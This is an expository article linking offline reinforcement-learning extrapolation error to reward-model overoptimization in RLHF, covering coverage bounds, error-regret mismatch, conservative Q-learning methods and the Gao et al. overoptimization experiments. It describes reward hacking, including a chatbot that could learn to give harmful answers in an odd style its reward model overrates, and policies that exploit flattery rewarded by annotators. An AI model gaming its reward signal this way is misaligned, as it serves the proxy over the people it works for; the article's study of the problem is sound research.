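# Offline extrapolation error as a model of optimizing against learned proxies

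## Learned proxies and the policies that maximize them

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to act from a fixed record of past decisions, without trying anything new. It uses the record to estimate how good each action is, then prefers the actions with the highest estimates. This can fail when the highest estimates are false ones for actions that the record hardly contains. Researchers call this estimation mistake extrapolation error. Many of them see the same failure in language models that developers train against a learned score of answer quality. Both cases raise the question of when a policy that maximizes a learned score stops serving the goal behind the score.

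### Policies, critics and reward models

A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. The true reward is what the designers want, such as correct and helpful answers. They can rarely compute it for every response a model might produce, so they optimize a substitute score, called a proxy.

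One learned proxy is the critic, or Q-function, which estimates the total future reward that follows an action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes the usual way to train one. For each recorded step, the training target is the reward observed at that step plus the critic's estimate for the next state multiplied by a discount factor below one. Training on targets that contain the critic's own estimates is called bootstrapping, and it lets an error at one state spread to the states that lead there.

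The other is the reward model, which scores a whole response. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting language models to human preferences. According to a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers often build a reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single number. They train it on annotators' comparisons of responses. In an example from the survey, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second.

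The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring response *w* to response *l* depends only on the difference of their rewards:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(s(w) − s(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(s(w) − s(l)), averaged over the comparisons, where s is the reward model's score, w is the response the annotator preferred and l is the other response. If the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher, the assumed probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that response one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. Any statement about a reward model's "error" therefore assumes that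 its scale has already been aligned with that of the true reward.

Many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem, so the reward model, unlike a critic, needs no bootstrapping. Both, however, are trained on data from one source and then used to evaluate actions from another.

### The coverage bound

The reference policy is the policy from which training starts. Its support is the set of responses it produces with non-negligible probability, and the support of a dataset is defined similarly. Reward-model data usually come from the reference policy or from a mixture of earlier models. Once a new policy begins to maximize the proxy, its responses follow a different distribution from those data. This distribution shift results from the optimization itself and doesn't require any change in the outside world.

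How much harm can the shift do? Fix a prompt, and write μ(y) for the probability of response y under the reference policy, π(y) for its probability under the new policy, and e(y) for the proxy score minus the true reward. The average size of the error under the new policy is

Σ π(y) |e(y)| = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · |e(y)|.

The right-hand side is an average, under the reference policy, of a product of two quantities. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the square root of the mean square of the first quantity times the mean square of the second. The mean square of the ratio is

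C(π) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)]² = Σ π(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)],

which is the coverage coefficient: the average, under the new policy, of its probability for a response divided by the reference policy's. The mean square of the error is simply the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy, M. Hence

average error under π ≤ √(C(π) · M).

The coefficient equals 1 when the two policies coincide and grows when the new policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If the new policy can produce a response that the reference policy never produces, the coefficient is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the same inequality for RLHF, though their coefficient is the square root of the one used here. They also split the coefficient into one factor for a change of prompts and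 one for a change of policy. A reward model can therefore receive unfamiliar input because users ask new things, even if the policy has barely changed.

For example, suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. All but one have a true reward of 0.5, and the proxy scores them correctly. The remaining response has a true reward of 0 but a proxy score of 1. The proxy's mean squared error is only 1/10,000, or 0.0001, but a policy that maximizes the proxy gives the bad response every time. That policy's coverage coefficient is 1/(1/10,000) = 10,000, so the bound is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. The actual error is also 1, because the policy puts all its probability on the one response that the proxy scores incorrectly.

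Partly optimizing the proxy causes a smaller error. A policy that gives the bad response half the time and spreads the other half over the remaining responses has a coverage coefficient of about 2,500 and an error of 0.5, which is again almost exactly the bound. Testing would probably not have revealed the problem, because a random test set of 1,000 responses from the reference policy misses the bad one about nine times in ten, and the measured error is then zero.

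An agent that learns online can try an overrated action, receive a reward of 0 and correct its estimate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that online learning can be unsafe because it explores, while offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot verify its extrapolations. Training a policy against a fixed reward model has the same problem as offline learning, because no new human judgments correct the model's scores, however many new responses the policy generates.

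A proxy's error matters because it causes regret, which is the true reward of the best policy minus that of the chosen one. If the chosen policy has the highest proxy score, its regret is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. The coverage bound applies to both amounts. Designers can do little about how well the data cover the best policy, but they can influence how much the proxy overrates the chosen policy, because they decide how to choose it. A pessimistic method ranks policies by a low estimate of their value that is still consistent with the data. In the example, subtracting the bound from each policy's proxy score gives 1 − 1 = 0 for always giving the bad response and about 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 for the reference policy, so the reference policy is chosen.

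Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a guarantee for greedy policies and another for pessimistic ones. The greedy guarantee depends on the worst coverage among all actions that some model in the learner's class could rank first, while the pessimistic guarantee depends only on the coverage of the best policy. That remaining dependence is unavoidable in the worst case for methods that pick responses using a reward model and a reference policy. For any such method, and any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest possible, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, construct a case in which the method falls short of a policy with coverage of at most C by at least ¼√(C · M). Better algorithms can remove the part of the loss that comes from choosing overrated responses, but in the worst case they cannot find good responses that the reference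 policy seldom produces and the proxy misjudges.

### Low test error and high regret

A natural reply to the 10,000-response example is to train a better reward model. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) examines how much better it would have to be. The paper calls the failure error-regret mismatch, meaning that the reward model has low expected error on its data distribution but the policy that is optimal for it has high regret. Lukas, who wrote the paper with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, gives the definition behind the theorems in a summary under the same title. For a given permitted error and permitted regret, a data distribution is safe if every reward model within the permitted error leads to a policy within the permitted regret. A single possible reward model that breaks this rule makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce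 it.

The first theorem shows that if the data distribution gives every state and action a positive probability, then for any permitted regret there is some error low enough to make the distribution safe. A second theorem extends this to training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, under some further conditions. But the error level that the paper proves sufficient shrinks with the probability of the rarest state and action, and the paper shows that this level is tight up to a factor.

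In the example with 10,000 responses, a proxy that is right about the others must overrate the bad response by at least 0.5 before a maximizer could choose it, which means a mean squared error of at least 0.000025. When the error is below roughly that level, maximizing any proxy leads to a good response. With a million equally likely responses, the level drops to 0.00000025. An ordinary prompt has vastly more than a million possible responses, most of them with a minute probability, so no feasible amount of training reaches a comparable level for a language model.

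The negative theorems fix a limit on the reward model's expected error in advance. Suppose that some policy has high regret and that its actions are rare enough in the data. Then there is a reward model that matches the true reward everywhere else but assigns those actions very large rewards. Its expected error stays within the limit because the data almost never include those actions, and the bad policy is optimal under it. Lukas illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its reward model has learned to penalize harmful answers, but the data contain hardly any harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The reward model can rate that style highly with almost no increase in training error, and optimization can then lead the chatbot to use it.

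Collecting different data does not always help. If there are many bad policies with no actions in common, no data distribution is safe, because its probability must be divided among all of them. With a thousand such policies, at least one gets no more than a thousandth of the probability. This condition seems plausible for chatbots, which could give a harmful answer in many odd styles.

The usual KL penalty, which penalizes a policy for moving its probabilities away from the reference policy's, does not remove the problem either. One theorem covers RLHF with this penalty and with comparisons as data. It requires that the reference policy give every response some probability, and that each prompt have at least one response with a low true reward that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. A reward model can then predict human choices to within the permitted error and still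 make a high-regret policy optimal, even with the penalty. The second condition probably holds for real language models, which concentrate nearly all their probability on a tiny share of the possible responses.

For training without a penalty, the paper shows that a distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Computing these inequalities requires the true reward, so the result is useful mainly in toy problems.

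These theorems prove that a reward model can have low test error and still be harmful to optimize, but they do not establish how often training produces such models. Lukas notes that deep learning tends to do better than its worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current alignment methods are immature. The theorems are best read as a reason to distrust arguments that infer safe optimization from a good validation score.

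Validation by correlation is open to a similar objection. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) considers someone who chooses among K candidates by a score that correlates with reality at r, and shows that the largest possible loss can't be ruled out unless 1 − r² is below 2.92/K. For 32 candidates, the correlation must exceed about 0.953. Viola applied the test to 70 validations of reward models on PPE, a benchmark in which the model picks among 32 answers to each question, and none of the correlations was high enough to rule out the largest loss. The same problem arises when developers pick the reward model itself by its benchmark score. RewardBench 2 reports a correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models, but ruling out the largest loss among that many would require a correlation above about 0.987. These too are worst cases. On PPE, the reward models with higher correlations did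 tend to lose less, so correlation is informative about typical performance even though it provides no guarantee.

### Three sources of error

The coverage bound holds for any error in the proxy, whatever its cause, so it is little help in finding that cause. In the 10,000-response example, the bad response could have received its score of 1 in three ways.

Annotators may never have seen the response, in which case the network estimated its score from similar responses. This is extrapolation error in the strict sense, the error of a learned estimate on inputs that its training data do not represent. Fujimoto and colleagues, who named the phenomenon in offline reinforcement learning, list three contributing factors. Data near the action may be absent. The recorded outcomes may be too few to represent a stochastic environment. Training may weight common actions so heavily that the estimate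 is poor on the actions the policy selects. Each is a shortage of data or training effort in the region where the policy acts, and correct labels there would fix it.

Even if such errors have no upward bias, choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value is overestimated. If a hundred actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. The agent picks that action and expects about 2.5 from it, though its true value is 0. Fujimoto and colleagues saw value estimates diverge in this way with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

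Alternatively, an annotator saw the bad response and marked it as good by mistake. This is noise, and more labels of the same response would average it out. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two problems separately. Disagreement among several separately trained critics indicates a lack of data, while disagreement among annotators about the same action indicates noise or an ambiguous goal. In practice, lack of data and noise compound each other. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 examples, with a separate "gold" reward model standing in for the true reward. Selecting responses by the proxy could lower the gold score even when the labels contained no noise. The decline was more pronounced when a random 25 percent of labels were noisy, and more apparent when the proxy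 had less training data.

The third possibility is that every annotator marks the bad response as good because they reward confident wording or flattery. The proxy then learns its data perfectly but measures the wrong thing. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this reward as a weighted sum, α times true acceptability plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature rewarded in the preference data. With α = 0.7, a response with an acceptability of 0.5 and the full spurious feature scores 0.65. A response with an acceptability of 0.9 and none of the feature scores 0.63, so it ranks lower. More comparisons from the same annotators would only reproduce this ranking more exactly.

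A bound by Lee and colleagues on the squared error of a learned reward has a similar structure. One term shrinks as the number of prompts grows, another, which contains the noise, shrinks as the total number of labels grows, and a third does not shrink. The third term has a narrower meaning in their setting, where the labels are right on average. It reflects only the inability of any function in the learner's class to represent the true average reward. A spurious preference is harder to detect because it corrupts the labels one would use to check the model.

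This distinction determines which remedies can work. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* proposes lowering the reward where uncertainty is high, and explicitly assumes that uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. That assumption is plausible for missing data and noise, but it fails when annotators and critics all agree on the wrong answer, because the measured uncertainty is then zero.

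Errors of the third kind can also occur among common responses. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 responses in the example instead have a true reward of 0 and a proxy score of 1, say because all of them flatter the user. The mean squared error is now 0.1. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over the 1,000 has a coverage coefficient of only 10, so the bound is √(10 × 0.1) = 1, and the error is again exactly 1. This is in-support error, meaning that the proxy is wrong about outputs that are common under the reference policy. A rule that forbids rare responses would block the single bad response of the original example but not the flattering ones, which make up a tenth of the reference policy's answers.

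## Offline Q-learning exploits its critic on unseen actions

Q-learning methods train a critic and choose whichever action it rates highest. They work well for agents that keep acting while they learn. But when they learn only from a fixed record of someone else's decisions, they tend to pick rare, overrated actions, as in the 10,000-response example, and bootstrapping then enlarges the errors.

### Where the unseen action enters

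Each entry in the record is a transition (s, a, r, s′): a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. For every transition, training moves the estimate Q(s, a) toward the Bellman target

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action with the highest estimate in s′

and γ is the discount factor. The data supply s, a, r and s′. They do not supply a′, which the algorithm finds by comparing the critic's estimates for all the actions available in s′, including those that nobody took there.

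Suppose the data contain two actions at s′, both worth 5, and the critic estimates both correctly. A third action is worth only 2 and is missing from the data, but the network outputs 8 for it, so the search returns it. With a discount of 0.99, the target becomes r + 7.92 instead of r + 4.95, which is 2.97 too high. Training then fits Q(s, a) to this target, so the error spreads from the missing action to one that is in the data. The training loss doesn't show the error, because the critic can fit wrong targets perfectly.

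A robot chooses from a continuous range of joint movements, so searching all of them is impractical. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output actions that the critic rates highly, and use its output as a′. In both versions s′ comes from the data, so during training only the action can be unfamiliar. Once deployed, the policy can also reach unfamiliar states.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the value Q-learning assigns to an unseen action can be arbitrary. If the critic is a table with one entry per state and action, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values for a different environment. In that environment, any action missing from the data ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the action's initial value in the table. A neural network critic instead extrapolates the value of an unseen action from other states and actions, and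 this estimate may be no more reliable.

### How the error accumulates

Suppose that the critic starts out exact, and that every backup (the calculation of a target from the next state's estimate) overstates the next value by 1, on top of any error already there. The first round leaves an error of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the second leaves 0.99 × (0.99 + 1) = 1.97. In general

new error = 0.99 × (old error + 1),

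which stops growing when the error equals 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. After 100 rounds it is already about 63. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, so an overstatement of 1 per step ends up covering almost the whole range of possible values. With a discount of 0.9 the final error would be only 9.

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) show more generally that the total error at a state and action is at most the new error from the current round plus γ times the worst expected error at the next state. They expect the new error to be high on unfamiliar actions, because training never directly reduces it there.

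The limit of 99 depends on the overstatement staying fixed. If the network's estimate for some unseen action is instead always 2 percent above those for the recorded ones, each round multiplies the estimates by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 before adding the reward, and they grow without bound.

### Three experiments on Hopper

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each of three experiments, they trained an agent offline with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on data from another DDPG agent.

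To get a diverse dataset with good coverage, the researchers in the "final buffer" experiment trained the first agent for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, and kept everything it experienced. The offline agent still performed significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were highly unstable.

In the "imitation" experiment, the offline agent learned from a million transitions supplied by a fully trained expert. It soon began to take actions the expert would not take, because the critic rated them highly. The critic's value estimates diverged, and the agent failed to learn the task.

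The "concurrent" experiment is the most informative. Two agents trained side by side for a million steps, using the same algorithm and a shared store of transitions, but only one of them acted to collect those transitions. The acting agent's value estimates were stable, while the other agent's estimates diverged and it performed far worse in every trial.

Both agents had the same data, so its amount and quality cannot explain the gap. The acting agent tended to try the actions it overrated, so the shared data included their worse-than-predicted results and could correct those estimates. The passive agent had started with a different policy and could overrate actions that the acting agent never tried, leaving no data to correct the errors. A dataset can therefore cover one policy well and another badly, which is why the coverage coefficient compares two policies.

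Some overestimation is even useful for an agent that acts in its environment. Fujimoto and colleagues compare it to "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a deliberate strategy of trying poorly known actions to learn about them.

### Unlearning

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues found a similar failure when they trained SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, on recordings of an expert in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. SAC's actual returns were negative, while its critic's estimates were large and positive. Kumar (2019) notes in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, a post about the same work, that performance could deteriorate as training went on, which researchers sometimes call unlearning.

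Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 100,000 transitions did not help, even though the curves resemble overfitting, which more data usually fixes. Extra demonstrations from the same expert mostly repeat what the expert does and add little about the actions it avoids.

A second comparison supports this explanation. An actor-critic algorithm without safeguards often did well when trained on data from a random policy, and its performance degraded much less than on data from more focused policies. A random policy performs poorly, but it chooses every action with equal probability, so no action is unfamiliar. If the quality of the demonstrations had been the main problem, the algorithm should have learned more easily from the expert data.

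Stopping training at the right moment would limit the damage, but finding that moment normally requires running the policy and measuring its return, which offline learning doesn't allow. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues leave to future work the problem of finding a stopping rule that uses only the recorded data.

### Restricting the policy to recorded actions

The most direct remedy is to keep unseen actions out of the target. Fujimoto and colleagues do this with batch-constrained Q-learning, whose target for a small, discrete problem is

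y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken only over actions a′ that the data contain at s′.

If the environment is deterministic and the data consist of whole trajectories, they prove that this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. It can do better by joining pieces of different trajectories. For example, if one run starts well but ends badly, and another passes through the same state partway and ends well, the method can follow the first run to that state and the second from there.

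With continuous actions the same action almost never occurs twice, so the deep version, BCQ, needs a notion of similarity. It trains a generative network to imitate the recorded actions in each state. To act in a state s, BCQ draws n candidates a₁, …, aₙ from this network, lets another network adjust each by at most Φ, and takes the candidate with the highest value:

π(s) = the adjusted action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q, where |ξ| ≤ Φ.

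BCQ imitates the data when it has one candidate action and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited. It also trains two critics and builds its targets from a weighted average of their lower and higher estimates. The lower estimate gets more weight, which penalizes actions for which the two estimates differ.

BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy in all three experiments and in a fourth, where the expert acted at random 30 percent of the time and its other actions were noisy. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on the clean expert data.

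Kumar, Tucker and colleagues argue that BCQ stays too close to the data. Its candidates follow the frequencies of the recorded actions, so the policy ends up resembling the behavior policy, their name for the policy that collected the data and the reference policy in this setting. In their experiments BCQ often performed about as well as plain imitation. Their alternative, BEAR, aims at a support constraint. It permits every policy π for which

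π(a|s) = 0 wherever μ(a|s) < ε,

where μ is the behavior policy and ε is a small threshold. Above the threshold, the policy can concentrate on whichever action it likes.

They bound the resulting loss of value, relative to the best possible policy, by

γ/(1 − γ)² · C · δ + L/(1 − γ).

Here δ is the average size of the new error in each backup, C is similar to the coverage coefficient but covers whole trajectories, and L is the most that a single step can lose because the rule excludes the best action. A looser rule reduces L but increases C. For a discount of 0.99, the bound is 9,900 · C · δ + 100 · L. Even when C equals 1, a new error of 0.001 per backup allows a loss of 9.9. Staying inside the support limits the error in each backup, but small errors still accumulate over a long horizon.

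The behavior policy is usually unknown, so BEAR approximates the rule. It maximizes the lowest estimate from several critics while keeping the maximum mean discrepancy between its own actions and the recorded ones to at most 0.05. This statistic compares two sets of samples by the similarity of their members. With few samples, it mainly reflects whether the two sets occupy the same region, while with many it also reflects how often different actions occur. BEAR worked better with four or five samples than with ten.

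BEAR beat BCQ and an unconstrained algorithm by large margins when all three learned from a million transitions collected by a half-trained policy. It was also the only method tested that learned well from both random and near-optimal data, although its performance sometimes declined during long training runs.

### Support and distribution constraints in a lineworld

Kumar uses a small example to show why the type of constraint matters. An agent on a line starts at S and must walk to a goal G. At every state in between, the behavior policy steps away from G with probability 0.9. Both directions are well represented in the data, so the critic has enough data to estimate the value of each.

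A strict distribution constraint forces the agent to copy the action frequencies in its dataset. If the correct step makes up 10% of the recorded actions in each state and the goal is five correct steps away, the probability of walking straight there is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A support constraint allows the agent to take the correct step every time, because that step appears in the data.

Loosening the distribution constraint causes problems beyond S, where some actions are missing from the data and their overrated values can spread back to S. The most common distribution constraint is a KL penalty. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy has π(a|s) proportional to μ(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β). Let d be the true advantage of the correct step over the wrong one. For the agent to take the correct step 90 percent of the time, exp(d/β) must be 81. Suppose that an unseen action beyond S has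 a probability of 0.001 under the fitted model of the behavior policy, and that the critic wrongly rates it 2d above the only recorded action. With the same β, the agent chooses the unseen action about 87 percent of the time. Raising β enough to reduce that to 10 percent also lowers the chance of the correct step to about 54 percent. A support threshold of 0.01 would allow the correct step and exclude the unseen action.

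Later methods implement the support rule more directly. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes one that imitates recorded actions with weights of exp(A(s, a)/τ)/μ(a|s), where A is the action's advantage over the policy's average and τ is a temperature. Dividing by μ cancels out how often each action occurs in the data, so the policy becomes proportional to exp(A/τ) within the support and zero outside. However, it also multiplies the weight of an action with probability 0.001 by a thousand, so a few unusual records can strongly affect the learned policy. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead applies a fixed penalty only when the policy leaves the estimated support.

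*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) acknowledges that distribution constraints had produced better results than support constraints on D4RL, the standard collection of offline datasets. Its explanation is consistent with the lineworld: a single penalty strength fails, even if an oracle chooses it, when the behavior policy is much more variable in some states than in others, and the D4RL datasets lack this property. The lineworld therefore shows how a distribution constraint can fail, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

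### Lowering the critic's estimates

A different approach leaves the policy free and corrects the critic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's training loss:

loss = ½ · mean of (Q(s, a) − y)² + α · [mean Q of actions drawn from ν − mean Q of recorded actions].

The distribution ν favors actions to which the critic currently assigns high values. The added term lowers the values of these actions and raises those of recorded actions. If an action is in the data, the squared error pulls its value back toward the target. No other part of the loss counteracts the reduction for an unseen action, so it is limited only by how the network generalizes from other actions.

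If the critic is a table and the data contain every action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y − α · (ν(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1).

When ν is the current policy π, the average deduction under π is α · (C(π) − 1), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient at that state. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) thus lowers a policy's estimated value more when its coverage is poor, without computing the coefficient. If α is large enough, the critic's average value under the policy is a lower bound on the true average, although its estimate for an individual action can still be too high. The α needed for this bound shrinks as the dataset grows.

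The deduction depends on how rare an action is, even if the critic estimates the action's value well. In the lineworld, if a policy takes the correct step 90 percent of the time, the value of that step falls by 8α and the value of the wrong step rises by 0.89α. Deductions also accumulate through bootstrapping, so one unit per step adds up to 100 with a discount of 0.99.

CQL often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier methods, and it was the only method tested that beat plain imitation on several datasets of human behavior.

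An uncertainty penalty tries to make the deduction depend on what the critic does not know. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, train N critics from different starting points and use the lowest of their estimates:

y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′)).

The critics tend to disagree on actions outside the data, but they agree on recorded actions because training fits them all to similar values there. If their estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is m − k · σ. The penalty k · σ grows with disagreement, and k grows with the number of critics N, from about 0.6 for two to about 3.0 for 500. In a test with ten critics on HalfCheetah data, the penalty was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training.

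This approach can permit an unrecorded action if the critics' estimates of it agree, which a support constraint cannot. With enough critics it beat CQL by a large margin on HalfCheetah and Hopper data, but one Hopper dataset needed as many as 500. An and colleagues found that the critics' estimates tended to rise or fall together as an action moved away from the data, so their disagreement stayed small even where all of them may be wrong. Training the critics so that their estimates changed in different ways cut the number needed to about a tenth. Disagreement is therefore an imperfect measure of error even when the only problem is missing data.

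### The remedies in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still attributes the problem to extrapolation error. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) says these errors spread through Bellman backups and calls regularization toward supported actions a common strategy. According to *SMAC* (2026), most methods keep the policy near the data, restrict the actions that enter the target, or lower the values of unseen actions.

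Much of the newer research tries to make these remedies less cautious. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that limited extrapolation can help when an algorithm controls it. One such method, DMG, builds its targets from a blend of recorded actions and actions slightly beyond them. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines conservative estimates with targets that span several recorded steps. This keeps the critic's estimates closer to the value of the behavior policy, which reduces the need for further pessimism. The method consistently outperformed single-step ones on D4RL.

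Longer targets reduce the error that builds up through repeated backups. With a discount factor of 0.99, if each backup overstates the value by 1, the final error is 99 for one-step targets but only 0.99¹⁰/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 9.5, for targets that use ten recorded rewards before consulting the critic. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested how much the horizon matters on datasets a hundred times larger than those in earlier work. Long horizons still held back performance, and shortening them reduced the accumulated bias and let the methods benefit from more data. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. If two routes bring the same rewards for ten steps and differ only afterwards, a ten-step objective gives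 them the same score.

Less pessimism is not always better, either. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) proves that a mildly pessimistic critic can generalize worse than a very pessimistic one if its pessimism ignores a symmetry of the task. Suppose a robot arm must reach targets in every direction, but the data cover mostly those on its left. A critic that lowers its value estimates only for movements to the right distorts the comparison between equivalent movements, whereas lowering all estimates by the same amount would preserve their order. Because the pessimism depends on where data are missing, gaps in the dataset also affect the correction meant to address them.

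Published comparisons of these methods also deserve some caution. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier researchers often chose settings through extensive, undocumented trials in the live environment, which provide feedback that offline learning is supposed to do without. Using a protocol that counts these trials, Jackson and colleagues developed two new algorithms that substantially outperformed established ones.

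### Good behavior from wrong rewards

A high score can also mislead about why an agent behaves well. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. On several Hopper datasets, the policies that a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC learned from these wrong rewards often did significantly better than the policy that collected the data, and better than plain imitation. In a few cases, they also beat policies ATAC learned from the true rewards.

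None of the wrong rewards encourages the robot to stay upright, but a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm avoids falling whatever the reward is. When Hopper falls, the episode ends and the data stop, so the algorithm gives the lowest possible value to whatever follows. Suppose rewards can range from −1 to 1 and the discount is 0.99, which makes the lowest possible value −100. An agent that receives −0.8 at every step and never falls has a value of −80. An agent that receives the same rewards but falls after 50 steps has a value of about −92, so staying upright is better even though every step is penalized. Li and colleagues call this tendency to remain within the data over the long term a survival instinct. They prove that a pessimistic agent approximately maximizes the reward it is given, subject to its trajectories staying within the support of the data.

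An agent can survive without hopping forward, but in most of the Hopper data, longer runs also had higher true returns. In one dataset, the score was almost proportional to the length of the run. Agents that stayed upright therefore tended to move well, because the data contained few ways to survive while moving badly.

The effect disappeared where the data lacked this bias. Every HalfCheetah run in the datasets lasts 1,000 steps, so good runs do not last longer than bad ones. Agents trained on this data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, except on expert data. More diverse data made the reward matter more, and could hurt agents trained with a wrong one. On Hopper and Walker2d data that mixed many behavior policies, agents had many ways to survive, and those with wrong rewards generally did worse than those with the true reward.

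The choice of algorithm mattered too. CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on Walker2d, another simulated walking robot. ATAC and another provably pessimistic algorithm kept the robots upright for longer, whatever the reward.

A pessimistic method's behavior therefore comes partly from the reward and partly from the dataset, and a benchmark score does not separate the two. Li and colleagues propose training agents on wrong rewards as a control, to measure how much of the performance comes from the data alone. If an agent does equally well with a reversed reward, its success is not evidence that its critic estimates the true reward correctly.

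Designers can also use the effect deliberately. In a set of simulated safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every transition that had incurred a safety cost, then ran ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The resulting agents performed about as well as the best specialized safe-learning method for each task and kept safety costs low in all but one group of tasks, so filtering the data served in place of an explicit safety rule. But Li and colleagues warn that if the data favor behavior the user doesn't want, offline learning can produce the wrong behavior even from the correct reward.

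## Reward model overoptimization in a controlled experiment

In Hopper, the simulator computes the true reward, so researchers can compare a critic's estimates with what the agent actually earns. A chatbot's true reward is people's opinion of its answers, which is too expensive to collect at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model's score as the true reward, in place of people's opinions. They measured how that score changed as a policy maximized a smaller reward model's score.

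### The gold reward model

The stand-in, called the gold reward model, has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow written instructions. The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

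The experiment used two methods to optimize against each proxy. Reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm changes the policy's weights to raise the proxy score. Best-of-N sampling leaves the weights unchanged, draws N responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, a decline called overoptimization.

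One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters and N = 10, best-of-N returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With N = 30,000, the answer was a pothole, and the gold score went back up to 0.55. The smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only in averages over many prompts.

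The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and human judgment. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### Two fitted curves

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the new policy π and the reference policy μ:

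KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/μ(y)).

This is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio used in the coverage coefficient. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the reference policy, they found that these curves fit:

best-of-N: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d).

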